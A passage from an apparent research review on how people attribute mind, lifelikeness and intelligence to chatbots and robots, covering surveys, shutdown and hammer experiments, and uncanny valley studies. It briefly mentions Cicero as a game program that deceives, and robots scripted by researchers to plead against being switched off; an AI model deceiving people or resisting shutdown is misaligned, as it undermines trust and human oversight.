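| Memory | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Hunger and self-control are clear cases, but consciousness belongs almost equally to both factors. So does thought, which is the capacity most like intelligence.

Respondents rated Kismet about as low as the dead woman on experience. They gave it a middling score for agency, between those of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl. They had not met the robot, and the description they read may have raised its agency score. Gray and colleagues told them that Kismet "perceives a variety of natural social signals" and delivers its own in return. This comes close to telling people that it can recognise emotions and communicate, both of which count towards agency.

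The two dimensions, agency and experience, are less independent than they sound. Before the researchers rotated the factors to align each with a cluster of capacities, the first accounted for 88% of the variation and the second for 8%. Most of the differences among the thirteen characters were therefore differences in how much mind people saw in them overall. The second dimension is useful because a few characters, including Kismet, God and the baby, don't fit this ranking. God was rated high in agency but low in experience, and the baby was rated the reverse.

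### Rival structures

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected to the method. Someone who compares a robot with a baby, and a woman with God, only on joy reveals how they sort characters, but not which capacities they think belong together. The researchers instead had most participants rate one thing, such as a beetle or a robot, on forty capacities, then looked at which ratings rose and fell together from person to person.

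Four studies, the last with 21 things from a stapler to an adult human, all produced the same three factors:

- *Body* included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear.
- *Heart* included embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong.
- *Mind* included remembering things, recognising someone, seeing and working toward a goal.

But when Weisman and colleagues repeated the original procedure, they found agency and experience again. Both structures may be real, with agency and experience describing how people compare beings and the other structure describing how they divide up mental life.

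Of the factors in these surveys, the body factor is the closest to lifelikeness. It included free will as well as hunger and pain, and the researchers suggest that this is because people think of living things as moving and acting on their own initiative. In three of the four studies, "doing computations" had a strong negative loading on the body factor, around −0.75, which means that people tended to see whatever was better at computing as less capable of bodily experiences such as hunger. Much of this must reflect the difference between robots and beetles, the only two things people rated in those studies.

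In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three dimensions, but with a different method and different boundaries. Feelings and bodily needs form a dimension called Affect. Knowing, remembering, perceiving and communicating belong to Reality Interaction, while deliberating, choosing and having moral values belong to Moral and Mental Regulation. In the first of the four studies, the last two dimensions correlated at 0.42, but neither correlated with Affect at more than about 0.2. People who thought something could reason tended to think it could also perceive and remember, but were not much more likely to think it could feel. When Malle asked which capacities people would want a robot to have, two of the dimensions split, making five. Affect split into negative feelings and positive, sociable ones, and moral judgment separated from understanding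 other minds.

Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, had people choose between opposed words instead of rating capacities. They found two dimensions, which they called emotion and intelligence.

Only one of the rival structures puts intelligence and feeling on the same dimension. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked students to rate at least forty things, including a chair, a virus, Siri and a human adult. One dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed mind, accounted for 80% to 85% of the variation in each of four studies. This contradicts Gray and colleagues less than it appears to, since their first factor was even larger before rotation. Ratings of different capacities are also likely to correlate highly when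 the things rated range from objects to people, so a single dimension may fit the whole range well and still misplace a robot. Tzelios and colleagues used only eleven capacities in all, and acknowledge that a longer list might have changed the result.

### Fourteen AI systems among ants and rocks

The most useful survey of real systems is by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They recruited a sample matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 975 people who passed the attention checks. The survey covered 26 things, including 14 AI systems. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26, chosen at random.

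Two questions measured experience by asking how far the thing could feel physical or emotional pain and physical or emotional pleasure. Two more measured agency by asking how far it could "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". Answers ran from 0 to 100.

All fourteen AI systems scored low on experience compared with an adult human, who averaged 96.93. The Roomba vacuum cleaner was lowest, with an average of 4.86, barely above a dinner plate at 3.64. ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's. The companion chatbot Replika and the humanoid robot Sophia scored slightly higher. The highest score, 16.87, went to Jennie, a robotic puppy that responds to touch with realistic movements and sounds, but this was still far below an ant's score.

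The AI systems scored higher on agency, from 21.85 for Jennie to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy by negotiating and deceiving. ChatGPT and the other two LLM chatbots were in the middle of this range. These scores are still low, as every system scored below an ant, a cat and a chimpanzee. Several scored about the same as a chicken, though, and Cicero did not differ significantly from a toddler.

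The difference between the agency and experience averages shows only that one is higher than the other. Comparisons within one scale are more informative because the ant and the rock serve as reference points. The best of these comparisons involves Jennie, which had the highest experience rating of the fourteen systems and the lowest agency rating. If respondents had just given higher marks to the machines they found more impressive, the same system could not have come first on one scale and last on the other. Still, Jennie and Cicero differ in almost every way, and the descriptions probably influenced the scores. Participants read that Jennie was for "companionship and emotional support" and that Cicero could compete with the best human players.

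The low agency scores don't mean people thought the machines were stupid. Participants read that AlphaZero, another of the systems, plays chess and Go better than the best human players, yet they gave it less agency than an ant. They also gave a chicken less agency than an ant. People may have been thinking of how an ant pursues its goals without being told to. A corporation scored higher than any of the machines, though few people would call a corporation clever in the way a chess player is.

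Other surveys give another reason not to treat agency as a measure of perceived intelligence. In the first study by Weisman and colleagues, working toward a goal belonged to the mind factor and self-restraint to the heart factor, so Ladak and colleagues' two agency questions may measure different things. Malle similarly separates planning from knowing and remembering. A chatbot could score well on the Godspeed intelligence scale by seeming knowledgeable and sensible, even if it seemed to have no plans and no impulses to restrain.

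### Ten per cent or two thirds

Two other American surveys seem to give very different estimates of how many people think ChatGPT has an inner life. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) questioned 300 people, about two thirds of whom attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. But in the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) ran in 2021 and 2023 with nationally representative samples, only 10% said ChatGPT was sentient. Chance can't explain the difference, since the margin of error for 300 people is only about five percentage points.

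The results differ mostly because of how people could answer. Colombatto and Fleming's participants used a scale from 1 to 100. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* explains that 1 stood for absolute confidence that ChatGPT was not conscious and 100 for absolute confidence that it was. The two thirds are everyone who chose a number above 1, which could include someone who chose 3 because they were almost certain that ChatGPT wasn't conscious but didn't want to rule it out. The AIMS respondents chose between yes, no and not sure, and the 10% are only those who said yes.

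Suppose ten people answer 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 on the longer scale. A researcher could correctly report either that 70% see some possibility of consciousness, since seven answered above the minimum, or that 20% think ChatGPT is more likely conscious than not, since two answered above 50.

A cut-off just above the minimum also includes stray answers. Ladak and colleagues' participants gave a plate an average of 3.64 out of 100 for pain and pleasure, so at least a few of them answered above zero. Under the same cut-off, those participants would count as attributing feelings to a plate, whether they answered carelessly, playfully or sincerely. Even without such answers, the average can be low when most people answer above the cut-off. If a third of people rated a chatbot's feelings at 0 and the rest at 7 or 8, the average would be about 5.

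The surveys also differed in wording, with the AIMS survey defining sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, while Colombatto and Fleming asked about conscious experience more generally. A respondent could believe that ChatGPT is aware of something without believing that anything is pleasant or unpleasant for it. Ladak and colleagues asked about pain and pleasure, which is closer to the AIMS definition, and their respondents were similarly sceptical.

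The AIMS researchers collected a newer wave of data in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares that wave with a second sample. The researchers asked respondents whether any sentient robots or AIs already exist, a broader question than whether ChatGPT is sentient.

| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | Yes | No | Not sure |
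|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally representative sample (1,099 people) | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Sample from Prolific (1,510 people) | 11% | 64% | 25% |

In the representative sample, 55% did not say no. That is much closer to Colombatto and Fleming's two thirds, and it is the fairer comparison because their figure also includes everyone who stopped short of a firm denial. The share who said yes was 17%, compared with 20% in 2023, so this survey gives no sign that the belief spread as chatbots became common.

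The second row is relevant to Ladak and colleagues' results because their participants also came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. Prolific users saw less mind in AI than the representative sample did, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences, so the general public might have rated ChatGPT somewhat above a rock. But the difference on the AIMS index of mind perception was only five points, which would not have brought any of the machines close to an ant.

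*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a Polish replication, supports the higher figure when people answer on the longer scale, from 1 to 100. Of its 1,736 respondents, 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and better-educated people were slightly more sceptical. The result shows that most respondents chose a number above the lowest, but not that three quarters of Poles believe they are talking to a conscious being. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, similarly overstated the American results when it announced them, quoting her as saying that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

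Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. Using it may encourage the belief, or people who see it as conscious may use it more. The two AIMS samples show the opposite pattern. More of the Prolific users had conversed with a robot or AI (64%, compared with 29% of the representative sample), but fewer of them believed in sentient AI. The two samples also differ in other ways, including religion and politics, so neither result settles whether familiarity makes a chatbot seem more conscious.

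*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people judged dialogue from LLMs. Signs of emotion and of reflection on its own thinking influenced how conscious a chatbot seemed more than its apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such reflection. The survey's results fit the idea that people use separate cues for intelligence and inner life, although the same phrase could make a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less so to others.

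### Concern, blame and trust

Researchers care about the distinction between agency and experience partly because it is linked to moral judgment. People hold something responsible when they see agency in it and want to protect it when they see experience in it. Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the thirteen characters, the answers correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

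In Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray illustrated the second link with a man in a persistent vegetative state. He said that people who think such a man has feelings find it wrong to end his life support, while those who see only "a lump of firing neurons" have fewer qualms.

For machines, the link between perceived experience and moral concern holds up better than the link between perceived agency and blame. Ladak and colleagues measured concern by asking how wrong it would be to harm each thing and how much moral concern it deserved. For the fourteen AI systems, ten more points of perceived experience went with 4.3 more points of concern, compared with 2.0 for ten more points of agency. They measured blame by asking how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how responsible it would be for a bad outcome. Here the increases were almost equal,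 at 2.8 points for agency and 2.6 for experience.

Perceived agency and experience together explained only 18% of the variation in moral concern for the AI systems and 11% of the variation in blame. Cicero was rated highest of the fourteen for agency but close to the bottom for blame. A self-driving Tesla was rated the most blameworthy, level with a chimpanzee, presumably because a car, unlike a board-game program, can kill someone.

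Jennie received the most concern of any machine, though less than an ant. Its average was 35.92, more than twice its score for experience. The next three were Sophia, Spot (a four-legged industrial robot) and the Tesla, all of which have bodies. Evidently people can think it somewhat wrong to damage a robotic puppy like Jennie without believing it feels much. Lifelikeness might explain some of this concern, but participants did not rate it.

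People trust a machine's advice more when they think it is intelligent, but not when they think it can feel. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 people rate an LLM's mental capacities and then complete a task in which they could revise their decisions after seeing its advice. Participants who thought the LLM more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who attributed more experience to it tended to follow its advice less. A general liking for the chatbot can't explain this, because it would have linked both ratings to more trust. However, the study did not vary how intelligent or conscious the LLM seemed, so the result doesn't show that making a chatbot seem less conscious would increase trust in it.

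Perceived experience may also put people off. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner linked it to the eeriness of humanlike robots.

### Reading about a machine and meeting one

Respondents in most of these surveys judged systems from a caption and a picture. Many of Ladak and colleagues' participants were unfamiliar with several of the systems, so they can't have been reporting how Jennie, a robot puppy, or Cicero strikes people who spend time with it. Someone holding Jennie feels it move and hears it whimper, while a survey respondent reads that it can do these things and considers whether a robot can feel pain, which is more like answering a question about robots in general.

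Even brief contact with a system can change how people rate its mind. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing it respond to three short prompts. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people also attribute different mental capacities to LLMs when researchers present them as companions.

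Surveys also miss people's implicit reactions, and a single rating can't show whether an impression of mind fades once the novelty wears off or grows over months of conversation. To track these changes, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly while they used a system. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Andreea Zaman and Scott Hale propose such a study to find out when users begin to see a mind in an AI.

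## Experiments with moving shapes and robots

In these experiments, researchers change something about a shape or a robot and see which of people's judgments change. The oldest experiments deal only with movement, and they suggest that a thing can look alive without showing any knowledge or skill.

### Moving shapes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing cardboard cut-outs frame by frame. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others wrote about living beings. Two saw birds, and most of the rest saw people,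 for example two men fighting over a woman.

The shapes had no faces or voices, so the impression of life must have come from how they moved. But the film's plot, which includes a fight and a chase, might also have suggested people. Tremoulet and Feldman (2000), in *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object*, avoided this problem by showing a single object that crossed an empty background and changed speed and direction at the same moment. Participants imagined that it was a particle under a microscope and rated it from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive). How alive it seemed depended on the size of the change in speed, the sharpness of the turn, the object's shape, and whether its long axis pointed the way it was going.

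The usual explanation is that such an object seems to move itself. A ball that speeds up and swerves when nothing has touched it must have some energy of its own, as *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this research, puts it. An object that moves steadily, or turns because something has hit it, doesn't usually look alive. In a follow-up experiment in *motion context and animacy*, the dot changed course just as it reached a stationary rectangle. People tended not to see the turn as intentional, presumably because it looked like a bounce.

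Even babies respond to these cues, according to *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, describes the impression as fast, automatic and irresistible. Viewers get it even though they know they are watching a dot on a screen, so knowing that something is artificial doesn't stop it from looking alive, at least for a moment.

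People who see moving shapes as characters sometimes judge their intelligence too, although few would call a swerving dot knowledgeable or sensible. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 women what kind of person each shape was. Thirteen used words such as "clever", "sly" or "crafty" for the small triangle, and three called the large one stupid or something similar, apparently because the other two shapes had shut it in its own house. In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) concluded that seeing something as alive may require crediting it with the minimal mental capacity needed to have intentions. An ant would meet that standard, which is much lower than competence or good sense.

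*The influence of eye position on the animacy impression* (Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka, 2025) cites evidence that the same kind of cue works for robots, which seem more alive when their course varies with large slow changes and small quick ones than when they move at random. Medaka, a small fish, will hunt a dot that moves in this pattern. *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings* (Kawabe, 2025) found that the position of an on-screen shape's eyes affected how alive it seemed but did not help people detect that it was chasing something.

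Mogi, Saito and Nakata (2025), in *MOFU*, tested whether a robot seems more alive when it changes size. Their robot, MOFU, is a fluffy ball on wheels that swells from about 21 to 28 centimetres across and shrinks again. In Japan, 498 people each watched one 20-second video and filled in the animacy scale from the Godspeed questionnaires. Swelling and shrinking made a robot that stayed in one place seem more alive. Turning on the spot did so only when the robot was not also swelling and shrinking, and adding a second robot made no significant difference.

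A robot that does nothing is bound to score low on items such as inert/interactive, so the best comparison is between the two robots that both drove about. The one that only drove averaged 2.62 out of 5 for animacy, and the one that also swelled and shrank averaged 3.16. Only 81 people took part instead of the planned 128, but the difference was clear (p = 0.001, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in a thousand experiments). The researchers did not ask how intelligent MOFU seemed. Swelling resembles breathing more than thinking, so it probably increased perceived intelligence less than animacy, but confirming this would require participants to rate intelligence too.

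### The iCat and Robovie experiment

*Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) measured how animate and how intelligent people judged two robots with very different bodies to be. The iCat is a 38-centimetre robot cat whose thirteen motors move its head, eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. Robovie II is 114 centimetres tall and gestures with humanlike arms, but its face does not move. Of 62 students at a university in Kyoto, 27 met the iCat and 35 met Robovie II.

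Each student spent eight minutes alone with the robot. They played Mastermind as a team, trying to work out a hidden sequence of coloured pins. The robot asked whether it could make a suggestion, and if the student agreed, it proposed a sequence that software had calculated. The suggestion always brought them closer to winning. The robot then acted happy or sad, depending on the result. A hidden experimenter controlled both robots using the same protocol, so they said the same things and gave equally good advice.

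The instructions said that after the game the student would have to switch the robot off, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When an alarm rang, the robot began to beg, saying, "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The off switch was a dial. As the student turned it, the robot talked more and more slowly, and it sped up again if the student turned the dial back. Afterwards the students rated the robot on the six animacy items and four of the five perceived intelligence items, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

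The researchers then compared the two groups. In the table, F measures how much the groups differ relative to the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the body had no effect.

| Measure | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 5.19 | 0.03 |
| Animacy | 1.71 | 0.20 |
| Quality of the robot's choices in the game | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Hesitation before switching it off | 0.50 | 0.48 |

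Students rated Robovie as more intelligent than the iCat, although they thought the two robots played about equally well, so the difference must have come from the robots' bodies, including how they moved. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that Robovie may have seemed more humanlike because it was taller and had arms. The students also looked at the iCat more often and for longer, and the researchers wonder whether the students thought it needed help.

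It is tempting to conclude that a robot's body affects how intelligent it seems but not how alive it seems. The figures do not support this. A p-value of 0.20 means that chance could easily have produced the difference in animacy, not that there was no difference. In fact, the iCat had the lower average on both scales. The two effects can be compared by converting each F into a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the groups measured in standard deviations:

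d = √F × √(1/27 + 1/35)

This gives 0.58 for perceived intelligence and 0.33 for animacy. To demonstrate a separate effect, the first figure would have to be reliably larger than the second. The gap is 0.25, and its standard error, allowing for the correlation between the ratings, is also about 0.25. Chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in three. If the true gap is 0.25, an experiment would need almost 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

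The same mistake is common in research on this subject. A reader sees one p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and another above it, and takes this as proof that the two judgments are separate. The difference between the effects needs its own test, which papers seldom include.

The correlation between the two ratings provides different information. Across all 62 students it was 0.555. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 31%. That seems to leave plenty of room for two distinct judgments, but some of the unshared variation is only noise in the questionnaires. The standard correction for unreliability allows for this by dividing the observed correlation by the highest one that the scales' reliabilities permit:

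corrected r = 0.555 / √(0.763 × 0.702) ≈ 0.76

The two numbers under the root are the Cronbach's alpha values for the two scales. The square of the corrected correlation is roughly 0.57, so by this estimate the students' ratings of intelligence and lifelikeness shared about 57% of their reliable variation.

The estimate is rough because the sample was only 62 people. The true uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.71, which puts the corrected figure between 0.48 and 0.97. At the top of this range, the two scales would measure practically the same thing. But alpha tends to understate the reliability of a scale with mixed items, like the animacy scale, which makes the correction too large. Students who simply liked the robot may also have marked both scales higher. Both problems inflate the corrected figure, so the real overlap is more likely to be below 57%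 than above it.

Bartneck and colleagues infer from the correlation that a smarter robot may seem more alive, but their experiment can't show this because they did not vary how well the robots played. The correlation describes differences between students, some of whom were more impressed than others by the same performance. It was higher for the iCat (0.61) than for Robovie (0.42), but with such small groups the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier conference paper by Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2007), *The Perception of Animacy and Intelligence Based on a Robot's Embodiment*, covers the same 62 students, so it is not a replication.

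### Switching robots off and smashing them

The begging robot came from an experiment in the Netherlands that did vary how well a robot played. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, used only the iCat, which gave either good or poor advice at Mastermind and was either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. The researchers timed how long people took to switch the robot off instead of asking how alive it seemed, reasoning that nobody would hesitate unless it seemed alive to some degree.

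| iCat's behaviour | Average time to switch it off (seconds) | Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice, agreeable | 34.5 | 5.0 |
| Good advice, disagreeable | 15.3 | 4.8 |
| Poor advice, agreeable | 17.7 | 4.2 |
| Poor advice, disagreeable | 11.8 | 3.9 |

All the participants eventually switched the robot off. Good advice significantly raised both perceived intelligence and hesitation, although the effect on hesitation was only just significant (p = 0.048). Agreeableness significantly increased hesitation but not perceived intelligence. The analysis included 38 people, with only eight in each of the groups that got good advice, and hesitation times varied widely between individuals.

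If hesitation measured lifelikeness, the effect of good advice would support the view that intelligence is a sign of life, and agreeableness would make a robot seem more alive without making it seem much smarter. But people might hesitate for other reasons. They may feel they owe a helpful partner something, want to hear the rest of its plea, or worry about destroying the researchers' work. Enjoyment is a less likely reason, because people liked playing with the smart robot less than with the stupid one.

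The later experiment in Kyoto tested the assumption, since it included both the dial and an animacy questionnaire. Hesitation did not correlate significantly with animacy. Among 62 people, even a correlation of about 0.25 would normally have been significant, so the relation was probably weak. This is a serious problem for the Dutch result, because although people treated a smart robot differently, the extra seconds they hesitated may have had little to do with how alive it seemed.

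The effect of agreeableness is also uncertain. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) covers a German experiment in which 85 people met a NAO robot. It begged about half of them not to switch it off, and these people were more likely to leave it on if it had earlier been impersonal rather than friendly. Perhaps a plea is more striking from a robot that has shown no feelings before.

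In a harsher test, described in *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) had 25 students each play for three minutes with a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy robot that crawls towards light, by shining a torch at it. The "smart" version had both light sensors at full sensitivity. For the "stupid" version, the researchers turned one sensor down to its minimum, so the robot wandered at random. In a pre-test with a milder setting, people did not find the robot any less intelligent than the smart one.

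The students believed the experiment was about breeding intelligent robots by artificial evolution. After three minutes, a laptop always announced that the robot had not evolved far enough. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer and said to kill the robot at once so that it could not pass on its genes. Students hit the stupid robot 9.6 times on average and the smart one 3.4 times (p = 0.045). Several were unhappy about it, and one said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy".

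Bartneck and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this experiment. The camera recorded no sound, so they could not measure hesitation or count how often the experimenter had to urge people on. The number of blows was unrelated to the number of pieces the robot broke into, and students who struck many times may have been bad with a hammer. Pity for the robot could have lowered the number of blows, if a student killed it with one strong hit, or raised it, if the student tapped it gently many times. Students may also have spared the smart robot because they thought it was expensive.

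The hammer study did not include an animacy questionnaire, and the researchers conclude only that the robot's intelligence affected how people behaved towards it. The hammer blows are even harder to interpret as evidence about lifelikeness than the time people spent at the dial.

### One correct answer

*Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks* (Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues, 2019) came close to varying only a robot's answers. It used a NAO robot and a test that psychologists normally give to children. In the study's video, a woman puts a ball under a cup and leaves the room. While she is away, another experimenter moves the ball under a bag in view of the robot. The robot has to say where the woman will look for the ball when she returns. The right answer is the cup, because she doesn't know that the ball has moved. Answering correctly requires understanding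 that another person can have a false belief.

Sixty people watched the video online. Some saw the robot point to the cup, which was the right answer, and the rest saw it point to the bag. All of them filled in the Godspeed scales for perceived intelligence and animacy before and after watching.

The right answer raised perceived intelligence (p < 0.01) but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, made no significant difference to animacy. In the New Zealand quiz, a NAO's right answers likewise made it seem more intelligent but no more humanlike. This study improves on the quiz by measuring lifelikeness itself, on a scale that was reasonably consistent after the video (alpha = 0.77).

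Still, this is another case where one result was significant and the other was not. The researchers published no averages for animacy, so nobody can calculate how much the two effects differed. With about 30 people in each group, they could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of around 0.7 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a moderate increase in lifelikeness.

Viewers who saw the robot give the right answer rated its social intelligence higher, including its ability to predict people's thoughts and behaviour and even to tell individuals apart. One remark about a cup apparently improved their opinion of several social abilities. If a good impression spread that easily, one might expect it to raise the animacy ratings as well. Barchard and colleagues found that social competence and naturalness are closely correlated, which also suggests that the robot should have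 seemed more alive.

### Movement, timing and gaze

Other researchers have kept a robot's task the same and changed how it moves. If people judge intelligence and lifelikeness from separate cues, better movement should mainly make the robot seem more lifelike, but the results are mixed.

In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) studied how a robot moves when someone turns it off. Forty students sorted screws by size while an industrial robotic arm leaned over and seemed to follow what they were doing. After about two minutes, the researcher asked them to press the off switch. For half the students, the motors cut out at once, which is how robots normally shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the power went off, as if it were falling asleep.

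Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described it in terms such as "dead" or "dying". Only three of the 20 who saw it fold up described the movement negatively. The gentler movement also raised three Godspeed ratings:

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Collapsed | Folded up | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 2.68 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.05 | 3.61 | 0.81 |
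| Likeability | 3.49 | 3.84 | 0.63 |

Oberlender and Erel report p < 0.01 for both animacy and perceived intelligence, but their test statistics correspond to p-values a little under 0.02 in an ordinary two-sided test. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than reported, though still respectable for a small experiment.

Changing only the arm's movement made it seem more alive and more intelligent, by almost the same amount. This counts against a strict version of the separate cues explanation. People may have taken the slow folding as a sign of control, and therefore of competence. They may also have mistaken the collapse for a malfunction. Since likeability rose too, a better general impression could explain all three results.

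The animacy result is also hard to interpret because the students filled in the questionnaire after the arm had shut down, and one item asked them to place the robot between "dead" and "alive". Someone who had just watched it "die" might choose a number near "dead" to describe its present state, even though seeing it die implies that it had seemed alive a moment earlier. The collapse may therefore have lowered the animacy score partly because it looked so much like a real death.

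Where a robot looks can also affect more than one impression of it. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and Mozos, 2021) reports an online experiment in which people watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper telling them which ingredients to click on to make a sandwich. Pepper looked straight ahead in one version and turned its head towards the correct ingredient in the other. The analysis included 150 people aged 65 or over and 126 younger adults, all of whom saw both versions.

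Head turns helped people of all ages find the ingredients faster, and raised the robot's ratings for competence, warmth and anthropomorphism. But older people's anthropomorphism ratings rose by only 0.08 points, significantly less than the 0.27 points among younger adults. Older people's competence ratings rose by 0.25 points, which was about three times as large as their rise in anthropomorphism, relative to how much individuals varied. The head turns appear to have made Pepper seem more capable to older people, at least, without making it seem much more humanlike.

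This is suggestive, but neither scale quite measures the judgments at issue. The competence ratings came from RoSAS, which shares two of its competence words with the Godspeed animacy scale. The head turns also helped people by showing them where to click, so a robot that moved its head just as much without pointing at anything would be a useful comparison. Ratings did not change significantly among the 116 people who noticed no difference between the two versions, who included about half of the older group.

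The clearest pattern comes from the smallest experiment, in which ten people watched and rated a robot arm. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) had the arm move a piece in Geister, a board game in which players hide which of their pieces are good and which are bad. The arm always followed the same path. Only its timing varied, with each new version speeding up one phase or shortening one pause.

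People perceived the robot arm as more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting the piece, and as more animate when it withdrew faster afterwards. The pause may have looked like thought, and the quick withdrawal like a living creature's reflex. The researchers had earlier asked human players to show that they wanted an opponent to take a piece, and most paused longer at the same point. So a pause that people used for a particular purpose in the game seemed to make a robot look generally intelligent.

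If the result held up, it would be close to an ideal demonstration, because two small changes to one robot would each have affected a different judgment. But the researchers compared six versions of the movement with the original on seven measures, for a total of 42 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about two of these should be significant by chance, and two were. The researchers do not mention correcting for this. They also did not test whether the pause affected intelligence more than animacy, or whether the withdrawal affected animacy more than intelligence.

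The same ten people also watched the movements on video, where neither effect was significant. Some features of movement may affect how people perceive a robot only when it is in front of them. If so, Sturgeon and colleagues' online viewers were unlikely to find their robot more alive, whatever it answered. However, MOFU's swelling did make it seem more alive on video. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest repeating the false-belief test with the robot in the same room as participants.

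## Experiments on eeriness and the uncanny valley

The robotic arm that folded itself up gently seemed more alive than the one that collapsed, and students also liked it more. The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts that this pattern will stop holding when a machine looks almost human. Masahiro Mori, a Japanese robotics professor, proposed the hypothesis in 1970 and illustrated it with a graph. The horizontal axis shows how humanlike something is, and the vertical axis shows *shinwakan*, a word Mori coined that English translators now translate as "affinity".

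Mori's curve starts low with industrial robots, which hardly resemble people and arouse little affinity. It rises through toy and humanoid robots to a first peak, drops below zero where something looks nearly human but feels cold and eerie, then rises to its highest point at a real person. Mori drew a second curve for things that move, with higher peaks and a deeper valley. He based the graph on his own experience and guesswork, and Stein and MacDorman (2024), in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, point out that he meant it as a guideline for designers, not a scientific theory. According to MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, Mori thought that only robots that still look like robots could win affinity without the risk of seeming uncanny.

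The hypothesis gives a reason to leave a clever machine looking lifeless. A company might give soft skin, a mobile face and a trembling voice to a capable robot that strikes people as a mere mechanism. If Mori was right, at some point each addition would make people like the robot less, even though it would be just as competent as before. His prediction is only about human likeness, so a robotic cat could presumably become much more lifelike without approaching the valley he described.

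### Whether the valley exists

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, seem to give different answers. Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies, with 3,556 participants in all. Every study had used the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism and likeability, and had shown people a real robot or a photograph or video of one. The researchers then fitted a curve to the averages:

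likeability = b₀ + b₁A + b₂A² + b₃A³

Here A is the robot's anthropomorphism score, and the researchers estimate the b values from the data. The equation needs the cubed term because Mori's curve turns twice, at the first peak and at the bottom of the valley. A straight line can't turn, and a curve with only a squared term can turn only once.

Likeability rose with human likeness and then levelled off, without falling, about three quarters of the way along the anthropomorphism scale. But the data could not have shown a fall, because hardly any of the robots were humanlike enough. Their median anthropomorphism score was 2.61 out of 5, and almost no averages were above 3.5. A third of the evaluations were of NAO, which does not look like a real child. Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject a drop in likeability. Even the levelling off is uncertain, since it occurs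 where they had the fewest robots.

In the same analysis, moving robots seemed more humanlike than static ones but were no more likeable, and movement did not change the shape of the curve the way Mori had expected. This evidence is weak because only 19 of the evaluations were of static robots, and the people who coded the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved.

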